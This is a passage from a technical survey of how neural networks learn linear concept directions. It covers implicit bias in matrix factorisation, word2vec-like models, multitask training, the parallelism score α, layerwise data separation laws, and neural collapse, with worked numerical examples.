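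Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the same stages in a model trained on real text. Word2vec learns a vector for each word by raising the inner products of words that occur near each other and lowering those of random pairs. Karkada and colleagues replaced its loss with a polynomial approximation around zero, used one set of vectors instead of the usual two, and chose weights for the word pairs that make the problem solvable. Training then amounts to fitting the inner products of the word vectors to a fixed matrix M. If P is the observed frequency of a word pair and Q the frequency expected if the words were independent, the entry of M is

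(P − Q)/(½(P + Q)).

This is 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance predicts and −2 for words that never do, so the approximation has finite targets and no part that grows without bound. With enough dimensions, word2vec itself would fit the logarithm of P/Q, which is minus infinity for words that never occur together.

When the vectors start small, they learn the eigenvectors of M one at a time, in order of their eigenvalues, until all available dimensions are in use. The equations match those of Saxe and colleagues. In experiments on two billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the approximate model resembled word2vec in its training dynamics and word-analogy score, and its strongest directions corresponded to recognisable topics.

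In this case, the loss, the data and the limit on dimensions determine the final result, rather than gradient descent. With d dimensions, every best fit to M uses M's d leading eigenvectors, provided their eigenvalues are positive, so any optimizer that minimises the loss would find the same subspace. Gradient descent from a small initialization does determine the order of learning, which matters if training stops early.

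Less is known about cross-entropy and transformers. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend the equations to next-token prediction with free embeddings, but only for squared error, because cross-entropy couples the parts to one another. They observed a similar order with cross-entropy. A two-layer transformer trained on sentences about living things had separated animals from plants by epoch 20, while finer properties such as living in water emerged between epochs 40 and 200. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) proves that the difference between trained and initial weights increases in rank step by step for transformers with diagonal weight matrices and small initialization. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its nonzero entries, so the proof shows that entries become active one after another. The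 paper also reports experiments in which the rank grew gradually without these simplifications. However, low-rank changes to the weights don't by themselves make concept vectors parallel.

### Why a norm may not describe the bias

In 2017 Gunasekar and co-workers conjectured that gradient descent on a product of matrices, from a small enough initialization, finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen gave a counterexample in 2020. The task is to complete a two-by-two matrix whose off-diagonal entries are both 1 and whose bottom right entry is 0, so only the top left entry x is free. The nuclear norm of the completed matrix is √(x² + 4), which is smallest at x = 0, and the rank is two for every finite x.

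Suppose gradient flow trains a product of two or more square matrices with squared error, starting from balanced factors (C = 0 for each neighbouring pair) whose product has a positive determinant. Because the factors are balanced, each singular value of the product changes at a rate that vanishes as the value approaches zero, so it never reaches zero in finite time and the determinant stays positive. This means x times the bottom right entry always exceeds the product of the off-diagonal entries. As the three known entries approach their targets, the off-diagonal product approaches 1 and the bottom right entry approaches 0, so x must go to infinity.

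Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity, although finite solutions exist. The matrix also gets closer to rank one in relative terms, because its larger singular value grows while the smaller one shrinks. Razin and Cohen conclude that no norm explains the bias in this problem and that a tendency toward low rank describes it better.

In the counterexample's matrix problem, a vanishing penalty would select x = 0, but unpenalised gradient flow from this start moves away from that solution forever, so the penalty may not reliably predict what gradient descent does. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, which concerns cross-entropy and a vanishing penalty.

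### What low rank does not give

Low rank limits how many directions a model uses, but the directions the decomposition finds need not correspond to human concepts. In the original table of four contexts, royalty and gender have the same strength, so any rotation of the two gives an equally valid decomposition. One rotation gives two directions, one that separates "king" from "woman" and one that separates "queen" from "man". The concept vectors are parallel whichever decomposition is used, but the decomposition alone doesn't identify royalty and gender as the two directions. With four times as many contexts for royalty, the strengths differ and the decomposition does identify them.

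Zhao and Thrampoulidis examined this in larger tables, with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts from children's stories or Wikipedia articles. Individual directions of the decomposition were mostly not interpretable. When they grouped words by the signs of their coordinates along the five to seven strongest directions, some groups made sense, such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. They also found interpretable groups this way in the unembeddings of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. However, a group of past-tense verbs shows only that these words lie in the same region, not that the step from present to past tense has the same direction for every verb.

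Low rank does not guarantee parallel concept vectors either. Suppose we replace the male and female contexts with one that allows only "king" and "woman" and another that allows only "queen" and "man". The centred table still has rank two and two singular values of √2, so its nuclear norm is unchanged, and it again passes the test of Zhao and colleagues. But its second direction now separates "king" and "woman" from "queen" and "man". The differences king − queen and man − woman point in opposite directions along it, so the parallelism score for gender is −1.

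## Shared labels and the course of training: when concept vectors become parallel

In the four-word example, regrouping the allowed words reversed the concept vector between "man" and "woman" but left the rank unchanged. Parallelism therefore depends on whether the training targets treat a concept the same way across contexts. Networks that learn several related labels at once have such targets, and experiments and a proof show that their concept vectors can become parallel. According to a newer theory, the parallelism score α can rise close to 1 and later fall as training continues.

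### Training on several tasks at once

Johnston and Fusi trained a second network on several yes-or-no tasks at once, using the deliberately nonlinear representation of five variables described earlier as its input. Each task divided the space of the five variables with a random hyperplane. After training, they fitted linear classifiers for new tasks to the layer just before the outputs, and tested whether classifiers trained on one half of the variables' range worked on the other.

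With a single task, the layer collapsed onto one dimension. With eight tasks, the transferred classifiers were more than 90% accurate. With nine, a linear regression fitted in one half also predicted the variables' values in the other half, with an r² above 0.8. The network had never received these values, only which side of each hyperplane an input lay on. Johnston and Fusi measured transfer rather than the cosines between concept vectors, so their evidence for parallelism is indirect.

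Their explanation is based on the dimension of the labels. With squared error and a linear output layer, the loss is lowest if the hidden vector is a linear transformation of the list of labels. For P tasks on D variables, the labels vary mainly along min(P, D) dimensions, because every task depends on the same variables. Ten tasks on five variables therefore share about five dimensions, and training strengthens a component with about that many dimensions. This explains the low dimension and why classifiers transfer, but it doesn't guarantee that a regression will transfer too.

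Johnston and Fusi tested labels without this shared structure by dividing the space of the variables into a grid and assigning each cell to one of two classes at random. The labels of any two such tasks were nearly uncorrelated, and networks trained only on these tasks did not recover the original variables. But when networks were trained on 15 hyperplane tasks along with more than 45 grid tasks, classifiers still transferred well. The network apparently used one common structure for the hyperplane tasks and added a smaller nonlinear component for the grid tasks.

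The result also held with less complete supervision. When each task applied to only part of the variables' range, the network needed 14 tasks to pass the same two thresholds. When each training example was labeled for only one task, it needed 11 tasks for the classifiers and 14 for the regression. A network trained by reinforcement learning, which received rewards instead of correct answers, reached similar transfer with about ten tasks.

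A linear classifier could already solve the tasks from the input representation, so the network did not need to untangle its input. Even networks whose layers were all as wide as the input developed the simpler structure. Something must therefore have favored that structure, but these experiments don't show whether it was gradient descent, the loss or the architecture.

### Why the cheapest solution has parallel concept vectors

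Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, identify a penalty on large weights as one sufficient cause of parallel concept vectors. They study a network with one hidden layer that predicts several binary labels, such as shape and colour. These labels are the concepts, and every combination of them has the same number of examples. The loss is the squared error plus a small penalty on the squared weights and biases.

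With ReLU units, their theorem covers two kinds of input. In the simpler kind, all inputs are orthogonal and have the same length, so they contain no information about which items share a shape or a colour. In the other, the part of the input that varies with the labels is at least as strong as the rest. If the hidden layer has at least two units per label, every global minimum of the loss has parallel concept vectors, with α = 1 for every label.

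A small example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose there are four items, one for each combination of shape and colour, and each item's input has a 1 in its own entry and zeros elsewhere. The network could use four hidden units that respond to squares, circles, red items and blue items, respectively. A red square then has the hidden vector (1, 0, 1, 0) and a red circle has (0, 1, 1, 0). Their difference, (1, −1, 0, 0), is the shape vector, and it is the same for blue items.

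The network could instead give each item its own hidden unit. The shape vector would then be (1, −1, 0, 0) for red items and (0, 0, 1, −1) for blue ones, so α would be 0. Both networks can predict every label exactly, but with the best scaling of the units, the squared weights and biases add up to about 8.8 in the first network and 10.1 in the second. Representing shape the same way for both colours lowers the total because one unit can respond to both the red square and the blue square.

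To prove that no other arrangement is better, Wang and colleagues rewrite the loss in terms of the hidden units' preactivations, which are their values before the nonlinearity. For any given preactivations on the training data, one can calculate the cheapest weights that produce them. The loss then depends only on how the units' preactivation patterns are distributed. If any distribution is allowed, including one with infinitely many units, this problem is convex, so every solution of its KKT conditions is a global minimum. All solutions turn out to have the same inner products between hidden vectors,

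hᵢ·hⱼ = b(m + yᵢ·yⱼ),

where m is the number of labels, yᵢ is the list of labels of item i, each +1 or −1, and b is a positive constant. The hidden vectors therefore have the same geometry as the labels, up to a shift and a change of scale. The labels form the corners of a cube or its higher-dimensional counterpart, whose opposite edges are parallel. All items with the same labels also share one hidden vector, which resembles neural collapse, the late stage of training in which each class shrinks to a point.

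Wang and colleagues extend the result to several other activation functions, including tanh, in the limit of a very wide hidden layer. For deeper networks, they show only that a solution of this kind is a strict local minimum, so a different solution might have a lower loss.

The theorem describes minima of the loss, not the path of gradient descent, so any optimizer that finds a global minimum would produce the same geometry. The loss isn't convex in the weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches a global minimum, although it did in the simulations that Wang and colleagues report. The bias toward parallel vectors is also explicit here, because the loss contains a term that favours small weights.

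### Generalising to new combinations

Parallel concept vectors help a classifier transfer from one context to another, but they are not always enough. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what else a representation needs for a classifier to recognise concepts in combinations absent from its training data.

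Uselis and colleagues keep the representation fixed and train a linear classifier for each concept by gradient descent with cross-entropy. The training set contains only some of the possible combinations of concept values. For k binary concepts, it may consist of one starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept. The classifiers must label all 2ᵏ combinations correctly, whichever combination is the starting one. Uselis and colleagues also require stability, meaning that the choice of training set doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

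These requirements can hold only if each internal vector is a sum of one vector per concept, with the vectors of different concepts at right angles. Gradient descent brings each classifier to the max-margin direction, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, and stability then forces every training point to be a support vector. Changing one concept must therefore shift the internal vector by the same vector in every context.

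Four points in a plane show why the right angle is needed. The blue circle is at (0, 0), the blue square at (2, 0), the red circle at (1.5, 2) and the red square at (3.5, 2). Both shape vectors are (2, 0), so α = 1, but the colour vector (1.5, 2) is not perpendicular to them. If we leave the red circle out of training, the max-margin boundary for shape is the vertical line x = 1. The red circle lies to the right of this line, so the classifier labels it a square. With a colour vector of (0, 2), the red circle would lie at (0, 2), where the classifier would label it correctly.

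The theorem depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent only in the classifier. It doesn't show that gradient descent makes the underlying network learn a linear, orthogonal representation. A network trained on ordinary data could fail to generalise in this demanding sense.

Pretrained vision models partly meet the conditions. Uselis and colleagues tested models from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn from captioned images, and the DINO family, which learns from images alone. On three datasets of images with known attributes, sums of one vector per concept explained 40–60% of the variance in the relevant part of the embeddings, compared with 12–42% for the random baseline. Directions for the same concept had an average similarity of about 0.54, compared with roughly 0.1 for directions of different concepts. Models with more additive embeddings were more accurate on unseen combinations.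 This correlation fits the theorem but doesn't establish that additivity caused the better accuracy.

### How a concept and its interaction grow

The results so far describe finished representations, but Yang and colleagues calculate α throughout training in a linear network with one hidden layer. As in the earlier examples, the items vary in shape and colour, and all four combinations are equally common. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the readout, the matrix that turns hidden vectors into outputs. The first layer follows gradient flow, while the readout is always optimal for the current hidden vectors, as if it learned infinitely fast.

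Under the symmetry assumption behind the formula for α, the shape, colour and interaction components of the hidden vectors develop independently. Let a be the strength of a component, meaning its squared length summed over all examples and divided by the strength of the penalty. Then

da/dt = c·a/(1 + a)²,

where c is proportional to the component's strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. A component grows quickly if the inputs make it easy to compute and the targets reward it.

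While a is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the component grows exponentially at rate c. The readout predicts a share a/(1 + a) of the corresponding part of the targets, so once a is large, the remaining error is small and growth slows. The equation is then approximately da/dt = c/a, whose solution is a ≈ √(2ct).

Let ν_x and ν_y be the interaction ratios of the inputs and the targets. The value of c for the interaction is then ν_x·ν_y times its value for shape. Early in training, this factor multiplies the exponential growth rate. Late in training, it appears under the square root, so the interaction ratio of the hidden vectors tends to √(ν_x·ν_y). Substituting this into α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν) gives the terminal law

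α = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y)).

Suppose the inputs are the corners of a tetrahedron, as in the earlier example with k = 1, so ν_x = 1. Let the target for each item be (s, c, 0.2·s·c), where s and c now stand for its shape and colour. The targets are almost perfectly linear, with ν_y = 0.04 and a parallelism score of 0.92. But the final α of the hidden vectors depends on the square root of ν_y, which is 0.2, so α ends at 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. Even a weak interaction therefore has a noticeable effect. With these inputs, a final α of 0.98 would require ν_y to be 0.0001.

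The terminal law describes an implicit bias of gradient flow, because the loss approaches zero whenever both components grow without bound, whatever their ratio. The ratio that gradient flow selects also minimizes the sum of squared weights. If a component has strength x in the inputs, q in the hidden layer and y in the targets, fitting it requires squared weights of q/x in the first layer and y/q in the readout. Their sum is smallest at q = √(xy). A vanishing penalty on the squared weights of both layers would therefore select the same α in this linear network.

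### When training ends in perfect linearity

The terminal law gives α = 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. The result of Wang and colleagues is consistent with this law, since their labels consist only of the concepts themselves, which makes ν_y zero. If both the inputs and the targets contain an interaction, training in this model never ends in perfect linearity.

This is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' proof that concept vectors become parallel in the limit, because the proof uses a simplified loss under which the shared part of the vectors grows without bound while their differences stay bounded. In the model of Yang and colleagues, the targets are finite and may contain an interaction. When they do, the network also has to learn the interaction, which keeps a fixed share of the representation.

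Neither model matches language-model training closely. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, as Jiang and colleagues assume, but text also contains many finite probabilities that depend on combinations of concepts. Yang and colleagues expect ν_y to be far from negligible in next-token prediction, because the targets are sampled from a distribution and not designed to isolate concepts. A strong linear signal in the inputs could compensate, since only the product of ν_x and ν_y matters.

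Ordinary training can also depend on the initialization more than the model does. In the model, the terminal law holds for any nonzero initialization because the hidden vectors keep growing, which makes their starting values negligible. This growth depends on the loss penalising the readout but not the first layer. Without any penalty, the hidden vectors stop growing once the network fits the targets, and an unbalanced initialization can permanently affect α, much as in the autoencoders of Shi and colleagues. If both layers start very small and balanced, the conservation law from the previous section again leads to √(ν_x·ν_y).

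### Near-perfect parallelism that doesn't last

α can rise above its final value before it settles. In the example with ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.04, the interaction at first grows exponentially at only 4% of the rate for shape. Shape therefore dominates the hidden vectors early on, and α approaches 1. Later, the growth of shape slows down while the interaction is still catching up, and α falls.

The rate equation has an exact solution, because a²/2 + 2a + ln a increases at the constant rate c. The table below uses this solution to track α in the example. Both components start at the same strength, so α begins at 0. Time is in units that make c = 1 for shape and 0.04 for the interaction.

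| Time | Starting strength 1 | Starting strength 10⁻³ | Starting strength 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With a starting strength of 1, α never rises much above its limit. With a starting strength of 10⁻³, it stays above 0.95 from about time 4 to time 175, and with 10⁻⁶, it stays above 0.95 until about time 370. Reducing the starting strength a thousandfold barely changes when α reaches 0.95, but keeps it above that level for about 200 more units of time.

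This happens because the interaction has to grow from its starting value before it can disturb the concept vectors. At time 100, with a starting strength of 10⁻³, the network predicts 92% of the shape part of the targets but only about 5% of the interaction part. The hidden vectors look almost perfectly linear at this point because the network has barely learned the interaction, which is the nonlinear part of the task.

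Yang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever ν_x·ν_y is below 1 and α starts below its final value. The highest α reached during training falls as the starting strength increases, approaching 1 for very small starts and the final value for very large ones. The time α spends near 1 grows like the logarithm of one over the starting strength. For any fixed length of training, a small enough start therefore makes near-perfect parallelism look permanent, even if the final value is much lower. Measuring α only at the end of a single run can't show whether it has settled.

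Yang and colleagues also compared their simplified training, in which the readout is always optimal, with ordinary gradient descent on both layers, and found the same main qualitative behaviour. It also appeared in networks far from the theory's assumptions. They trained small convolutional networks with residual connections on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects. The networks had to learn shape and colour while object size, orientation, and wall and floor colours varied at random. Over 20 runs per setting, larger initial weights led to a lower maximum α in the last layer, as the theory predicts. In a separate run with a deep convolutional network, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

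These experiments support the predicted effect of initialization and show that training doesn't always end in perfect linearity. They don't test the terminal law precisely, because the interaction ratios of real images and the networks' nonlinear layers complicate the comparison. Depth also matters, since in the linear theory extra layers bring the final α closer to the targets' α.

### What nonlinearities do to concept vectors

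If the hidden layer has a nonlinearity, α can be measured on the preactivations or on the units' outputs. For very wide layers whose preactivations follow a joint normal distribution, Yang and colleagues prove an attenuation law, in which the nonlinearity multiplies α by a factor between 0 and 1. The nonlinearity therefore never makes the concept vectors more parallel if α was positive. The proof covers the error function, which is S-shaped like tanh, and leaky ReLU, which scales negative values down by a constant factor. Ordinary ReLU is the special case where that factor is zero.

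Suppose each hidden unit has the preactivation u·s + v·c, where u and v are random weights from the same normal distribution. Before the nonlinearity, α = 1 because there is no interaction. A unit with u = v = 1 has the value 2 for a red square, 0 for a blue square or a red circle, and −2 for a blue circle. After ReLU, it responds only to the red square, so it detects a combination. Averaged over all units, the formula of Yang and colleagues gives α = 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47. The error function treats positive and negative values symmetrically and leaves α at 1 in this case.

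At the minima found by Wang and colleagues, each unit responds to one value of one label. Its preactivations are already zero or positive, so ReLU doesn't change them and α remains 1. The assumption of normally distributed preactivations therefore matters a lot, because training can remove the attenuation if it leads to such specialised units.

Nonlinearities also change how α develops during training. With the error function, the final α of the preactivations is close to the linear prediction if the function is nearly linear over the relevant range and the readout penalty is weak enough. With ReLU, α depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. In a linear network, targets without interaction lead to α = 1 whatever the inputs are. Yang and colleagues show that with ReLU, when shape and colour are equally strong and the data are centred, this holds only if ν_x is at most 1. Their equation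 gives a final α of about 0.12 for ν_x = 3, and α approaches −1 as ν_x becomes very large.

For two concepts, Wang and colleagues' condition on the inputs also amounts to ν_x ≤ 1. The two theories reach this threshold from different assumptions about the hidden units and the penalty, which strengthens the case that perfect labels alone can't guarantee parallel concept vectors in a ReLU network.

Yang and colleagues tested the attenuation law in the Gemma 4 experiment described earlier. They replaced one nonlinearity, the GELU function, with the identity and ran the trained model again, which raised α for all 18 bilingual concepts. In every layer of DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the same change either raised α for shape or left it unchanged.

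α increases in both models, as the law predicts, although the proof doesn't cover GELU or blocks whose output is added to their input. Removing a nonlinearity from a trained model also changes what the block computes, so the increase may have other causes. Because the test alters a model after training, it can't show whether α in Gemma 4 would have kept changing with further training.

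## How linear separability grows from layer to layer

Most of the results so far concern the last layer or a network with one hidden layer. Trained networks usually have many layers, and their classes become easier to separate linearly in later layers. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio fitted a linear probe to each layer of trained image classifiers and found that probe accuracy rose from the early layers to the late ones. The training loss depends only on the final output, so it has no term for how separable the classes are in earlier layers.

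### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how regular this progress is. At each layer, the matrix SS_w describes how items scatter around the mean of their own class, and SS_b describes how the class means scatter around the overall mean. The separation fuzziness is

D = Tr(SS_w · SS_b⁺),

where the pseudo-inverse SS_b⁺ inverts SS_b only in the directions in which the class means differ, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For two equally large classes, D considers only the line through the two class means. It is the variance of the items around their own mean along this line, divided by the variance of the means. If the means lie at +1 and −1 and the items scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.5, D is 0.25.

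In trained networks, D falls by nearly the same factor ρ at every layer, so after l layers

D_l ≈ ρˡ · D₀.

He and Su trained ReLU networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1, whether they used plain stochastic gradient descent, momentum or Adam. In the 20-layer network trained with Adam, the decay ratio ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers and fell to about 2% of its initial value by the last hidden layer.

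This pattern results from training. In an untrained network, D may increase with depth. Early in training, the lower layers improve faster than the upper layers, which catch up later. In the 20-layer network, the law began to appear after about 100 passes through the data and continued to become clearer up to 600 passes.

The law also held on other image datasets, with unequal class sizes and, less precisely, in convolutional networks. In residual networks it held only when He and Su counted each block of layers as one step. It failed in the language model BERT and in networks without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values within a batch of examples.

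Equal progress at every layer also depends on how the network is trained, not only on reaching a low loss. He and Su compared two networks with about the same training loss and training accuracy, one trained normally and the other with part of it frozen. Only the normally trained network followed the law, and its test accuracy was higher (23.85% against 19.67%).

Classes can also separate in networks trained without labels. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) measured this in deep belief networks, which learn to model images one layer at a time. On MNIST digits, separation improved over tens of layers. Some of this improvement must therefore come from the structure of the images, since images of the same digit resemble one another.

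He and Su suggest that equal steps are useful because they make the total reduction less sensitive to small changes in the layers' ratios D_{l+1}/D_l. The total reduction is the product of these ratios. For a given total, changing every ratio by the same small amount changes the product least when the ratios are equal. For example, if two steps reduce D to 0.01 of its initial value, adding 0.001 to both ratios changes the total by about 2% when the ratios are 0.1 and 0.1, but by about 5% when they are 0.5 and 0.02. This argument doesn't explain why gradient descent produces equal steps.

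### A similar law for next-token prediction

BERT didn't follow the original law, but He and Su later found a related pattern in language models, described in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2024). At each layer, they fitted a linear regression to predict the next token's index number in the vocabulary from the current token's vector. The prediction residual is the share of the variance in this number that the regression leaves unexplained.

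He and Su found that the logarithm of the residual fell almost linearly with depth in every model they show for this test, with correlations of −0.983 or stronger. The models include versions of GPT, Llama, Mistral and phi, as well as RWKV and Mamba, which are not transformers. In Pythia-1B the pattern appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. They conclude that every layer contributes equally and that a model has half of its predictive ability at the middle layer.

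Strong correlations are not enough to support that conclusion. If the logarithm fell in proportion to the 1.5th power of depth, the correlation would still be about −0.99, but the first half of the layers would contribute only 35% of the total fall. For most models, He and Su report results on whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest correlation. The total fall can also be small. In GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993, so the residual decreases by only about 7% from the first of its 12 layers to the last.

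The measure is unusual because a token's index number has no direct meaning. The usual method of building a vocabulary tends to give common strings low numbers, so the regression may partly predict how common the next token is. The law doesn't appear with the other measures that He and Su tried. It also fails in T5, a model with a separate encoder and decoder, even on T5's own training task. The law is evidence of gradual progress toward predicting the next token, but it provides little evidence about directions for concepts.

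### How deep linear networks compress classes

A proof of equal steps exists for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, study such networks with L layers, trained with squared error to assign inputs to K classes of n examples each. The target is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. They use a simpler measure than He and Su, the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between class means:

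C = Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B).

The theorem assumes that all inputs have nearly unit length and are nearly orthogonal, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples. It also assumes three properties of the trained weights:

- The product of the matrices fits every label exactly and has the smallest norm among the products that do.
- Neighbouring layers are balanced, as under the conservation law described earlier for factors that start near zero.
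- Apart from the K largest and K smallest singular values, every hidden layer's matrix has singular values close to one small number ε.

Under these assumptions, each layer multiplies C by roughly

ε²/n^(1/L).

To derive this factor, suppose the inputs are exactly orthonormal. The full product must then stretch each of the K class directions by √n. Balanced layers contribute equally to this stretch, so each layer stretches them by n^(1/(2L)). Differences between members of the same class lie in other directions, and each layer multiplies nearly all of these by ε. Squaring both factors and dividing the second by the first gives the result. With 100 examples per class, six layers and ε = 0.3, C falls by a factor of about 24 at each layer.

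Wang, Li and colleagues derive the three properties of the weights in a restricted case. The inputs must be exactly orthonormal, there must be as many of them as they have dimensions, and each initial weight matrix must be an orthogonal matrix multiplied by a small number ξ. If gradient flow then reaches a global minimum, the properties hold with ε = ξ. Gradient flow therefore enlarges the singular values for the class directions and leaves most singular values at their small initial value, rather than shrinking the differences within a class.

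This is an implicit bias that depends on the initialization. Another network could fit the labels equally well while amplifying the differences within classes in its hidden layers and removing them only at the output. Gradient flow from small, balanced weights doesn't reach that solution.

The second part of the theorem is weaker. It gives a lower bound on how far apart in direction the class means are. This bound rises linearly with depth, but that doesn't prove that the angles between the means increase. The bound is also informative only if the inputs are very close to orthogonal and the layers very close to balanced.

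An earlier paper, *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023), derived that a ratio of this kind decays at least geometrically. Its plots show nearly log-linear decay in trained linear and ReLU networks of several depths.

### Compression is different from separation

The theorem doesn't fully explain the law of data separation, because the two measures can behave differently. Suppose two classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their members vary only in the second coordinate. If each layer halves the second coordinate, C falls to a quarter of its previous value at every layer. But D is zero throughout, because it excludes variation at right angles to the difference between the means. Exactly orthonormal inputs also vary only at right angles to that difference within each class, so D is zero before the first layer.

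A linear layer leaves separability unchanged if it keeps distinct points distinct; otherwise, it can reduce separability but not increase it. He and Su add that linear maps leave D roughly unchanged, so they regard nonlinearity as essential to their law.

Wang, Li and colleagues instead treat linear layers as a model for the later part of a nonlinear network. They trained two eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with ReLU throughout and one with three ReLU layers followed by five linear ones. In both, a linear probe on an early layer could already classify the training images almost perfectly. The later layers then reduced the number of directions in which the vectors varied, whether or not those layers were linear. In a related experiment, adding linear layers on top of two ReLU layers improved test accuracy, even though a single linear layer that is wide enough can compute anything that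 several in a row can.

The early nonlinear layers have to do the separating. Christian Keup and Moritz Helias argued in 2022 that they do so mainly by folding the data into unused dimensions. The flat square of shapes and colours from earlier shows how a fold works. With s and c for shape and colour, each +1 or −1, "same or different" is not separable in the vectors (s, c). Suppose the next layer has two ReLU units that compute max(0, s + c) and max(0, −s − c):

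| Item | Input | Hidden vector |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The layer has folded the square along its diagonal. The two coordinates now sum to 2 for items with s = c and to 0 for the others, so a single line separates the two groups.

But the fold has also changed the shape vectors. The step from circle to square is now (2, 0) for red items and (0, −2) for blue ones, so α has fallen from 1 to 0. Shape is no longer separable, because the red circle and the blue square coincide. A wider layer could preserve shape as well, but the example shows that a network can separate its training labels better while making the vectors of another concept less parallel.

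A second limitation of the linear theory is that it leaves out nonlinearity and simplifies the data, so He and Su doubt its relevance to language models. They also discuss an analogy between the layers of a network and blocks joined by springs, but regard it as mainly heuristic because it doesn't link friction and elastic energy to specific parts of a network.

### How parallelism changes with depth

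Yang and colleagues extend their theory of α to linear networks with L hidden layers. They assume that, for each component, such as shape or the interaction, all layers contribute the same gain throughout training. At the end of training, layer ℓ has the interaction ratio

ν = ν_x^(1 − ℓ/(L+1)) · ν_y^(ℓ/(L+1)),

where ν_x and ν_y are again the interaction ratios of the inputs and the targets. Yang and colleagues write the law as a weighted average of arctanh α, which is equivalent because arctanh α = −½ ln ν. With one hidden layer, the formula gives √(ν_x·ν_y), as before. In a deeper network, every layer multiplies ν by the same factor, much as every layer multiplies C by a similar factor in the theorem on compression.

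Suppose again that the inputs form a tetrahedron, with α = 0, and that the targets have an interaction ratio of 0.04, which corresponds to α = 0.92. A network with one hidden layer reaches 0.67. With four hidden layers, the values are:

| Layer | Interaction ratio ν | Parallelism score α |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
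| Targets | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The deeper network's last hidden layer reaches 0.86, compared with 0.67 for the shallow network's only hidden layer, but its first hidden layer is less linear than that only layer. Each added layer brings the last hidden layer closer to the targets. Depth therefore increases α only if the concept is more linear in the targets than in the inputs. If the concept isn't perfectly linear in the targets, depth can't make it so unless it is already perfectly linear in the inputs.

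Experiments on nonlinear networks support the direction of the effect. In the residual networks that Yang and colleagues trained on 3dshapes, the final α of the last layer increased with the number of layers, and in a network of depth 8, it also increased from layer to layer. α for shape also improved from layer to layer in DINOv3, the image model described earlier. Recordings from macaque monkeys showed the same trend, as two visual concepts had more parallel vectors in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier stage of visual processing. None of these systems meets the theory's assumptions, so the comparisons don't test the exact formula.

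### Neural collapse

If a classifier keeps training after it labels every training example correctly, the last-layer vectors of each class often approach a single point. The K class points also approach the corners of a regular simplex, where every pair is equally far apart. This is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described this effect, known as neural collapse, in 2020.

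Wang, Li and colleagues point out that almost all proofs of neural collapse treat the last-layer vectors as free variables, which leaves out the inputs and all earlier layers. Their theorem for deep linear networks accounts for both. If such a network is deep enough and its inputs are nearly orthogonal, the last-layer vectors of each class concentrate around their mean, and the class means are nearly at right angles to each other. After we subtract the overall mean, the class means form approximately a regular simplex.

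Wang, Li and colleagues also list later proofs for more realistic networks, including one for ReLU networks with two and three layers and another for nonlinear networks that end in at least two linear layers. In 2025 Peter Súkeník, Christoph Lampert and Marco Mondelli proved that the global minima of deep residual networks and transformers, trained with a penalty on the weights, are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation gets closer as depth grows. Like the theorem of Wang, Johnston and Fusi on parallel concept vectors, this result concerns the minima of a penalised loss, so it doesn't show that gradient descent reaches them.

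Neural collapse makes classes easy to separate, but it doesn't make concepts linear. Suppose a network classifies the four combinations of shape and colour as four separate classes with one-hot targets. After collapse, the class points form a regular tetrahedron, as in the earlier four-point example with k = 1, so α = 0 for both shape and colour. If the network instead predicts shape and colour as two binary labels, the targets form a rectangle, and at the minima found by Wang, Johnston and Fusi the hidden vectors do too, so α = 1 for both concepts. In both cases, all items with the same shape and colour share one point, and the only difference in the training data is how the items are labelled.

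Depth can make concepts less linear in a network with one-hot targets, which have ν_y = 1. Suppose the inputs are nearly linear, with ν_x = 0.04 and α = 0.92. By Yang and colleagues' law, a single hidden layer ends with α = 0.67, but the last of four hidden layers ends with only 0.31. Good separation of the four classes comes with poor parallelism because one-hot labels treat the red square as no more similar to the red circle than to the blue circle.

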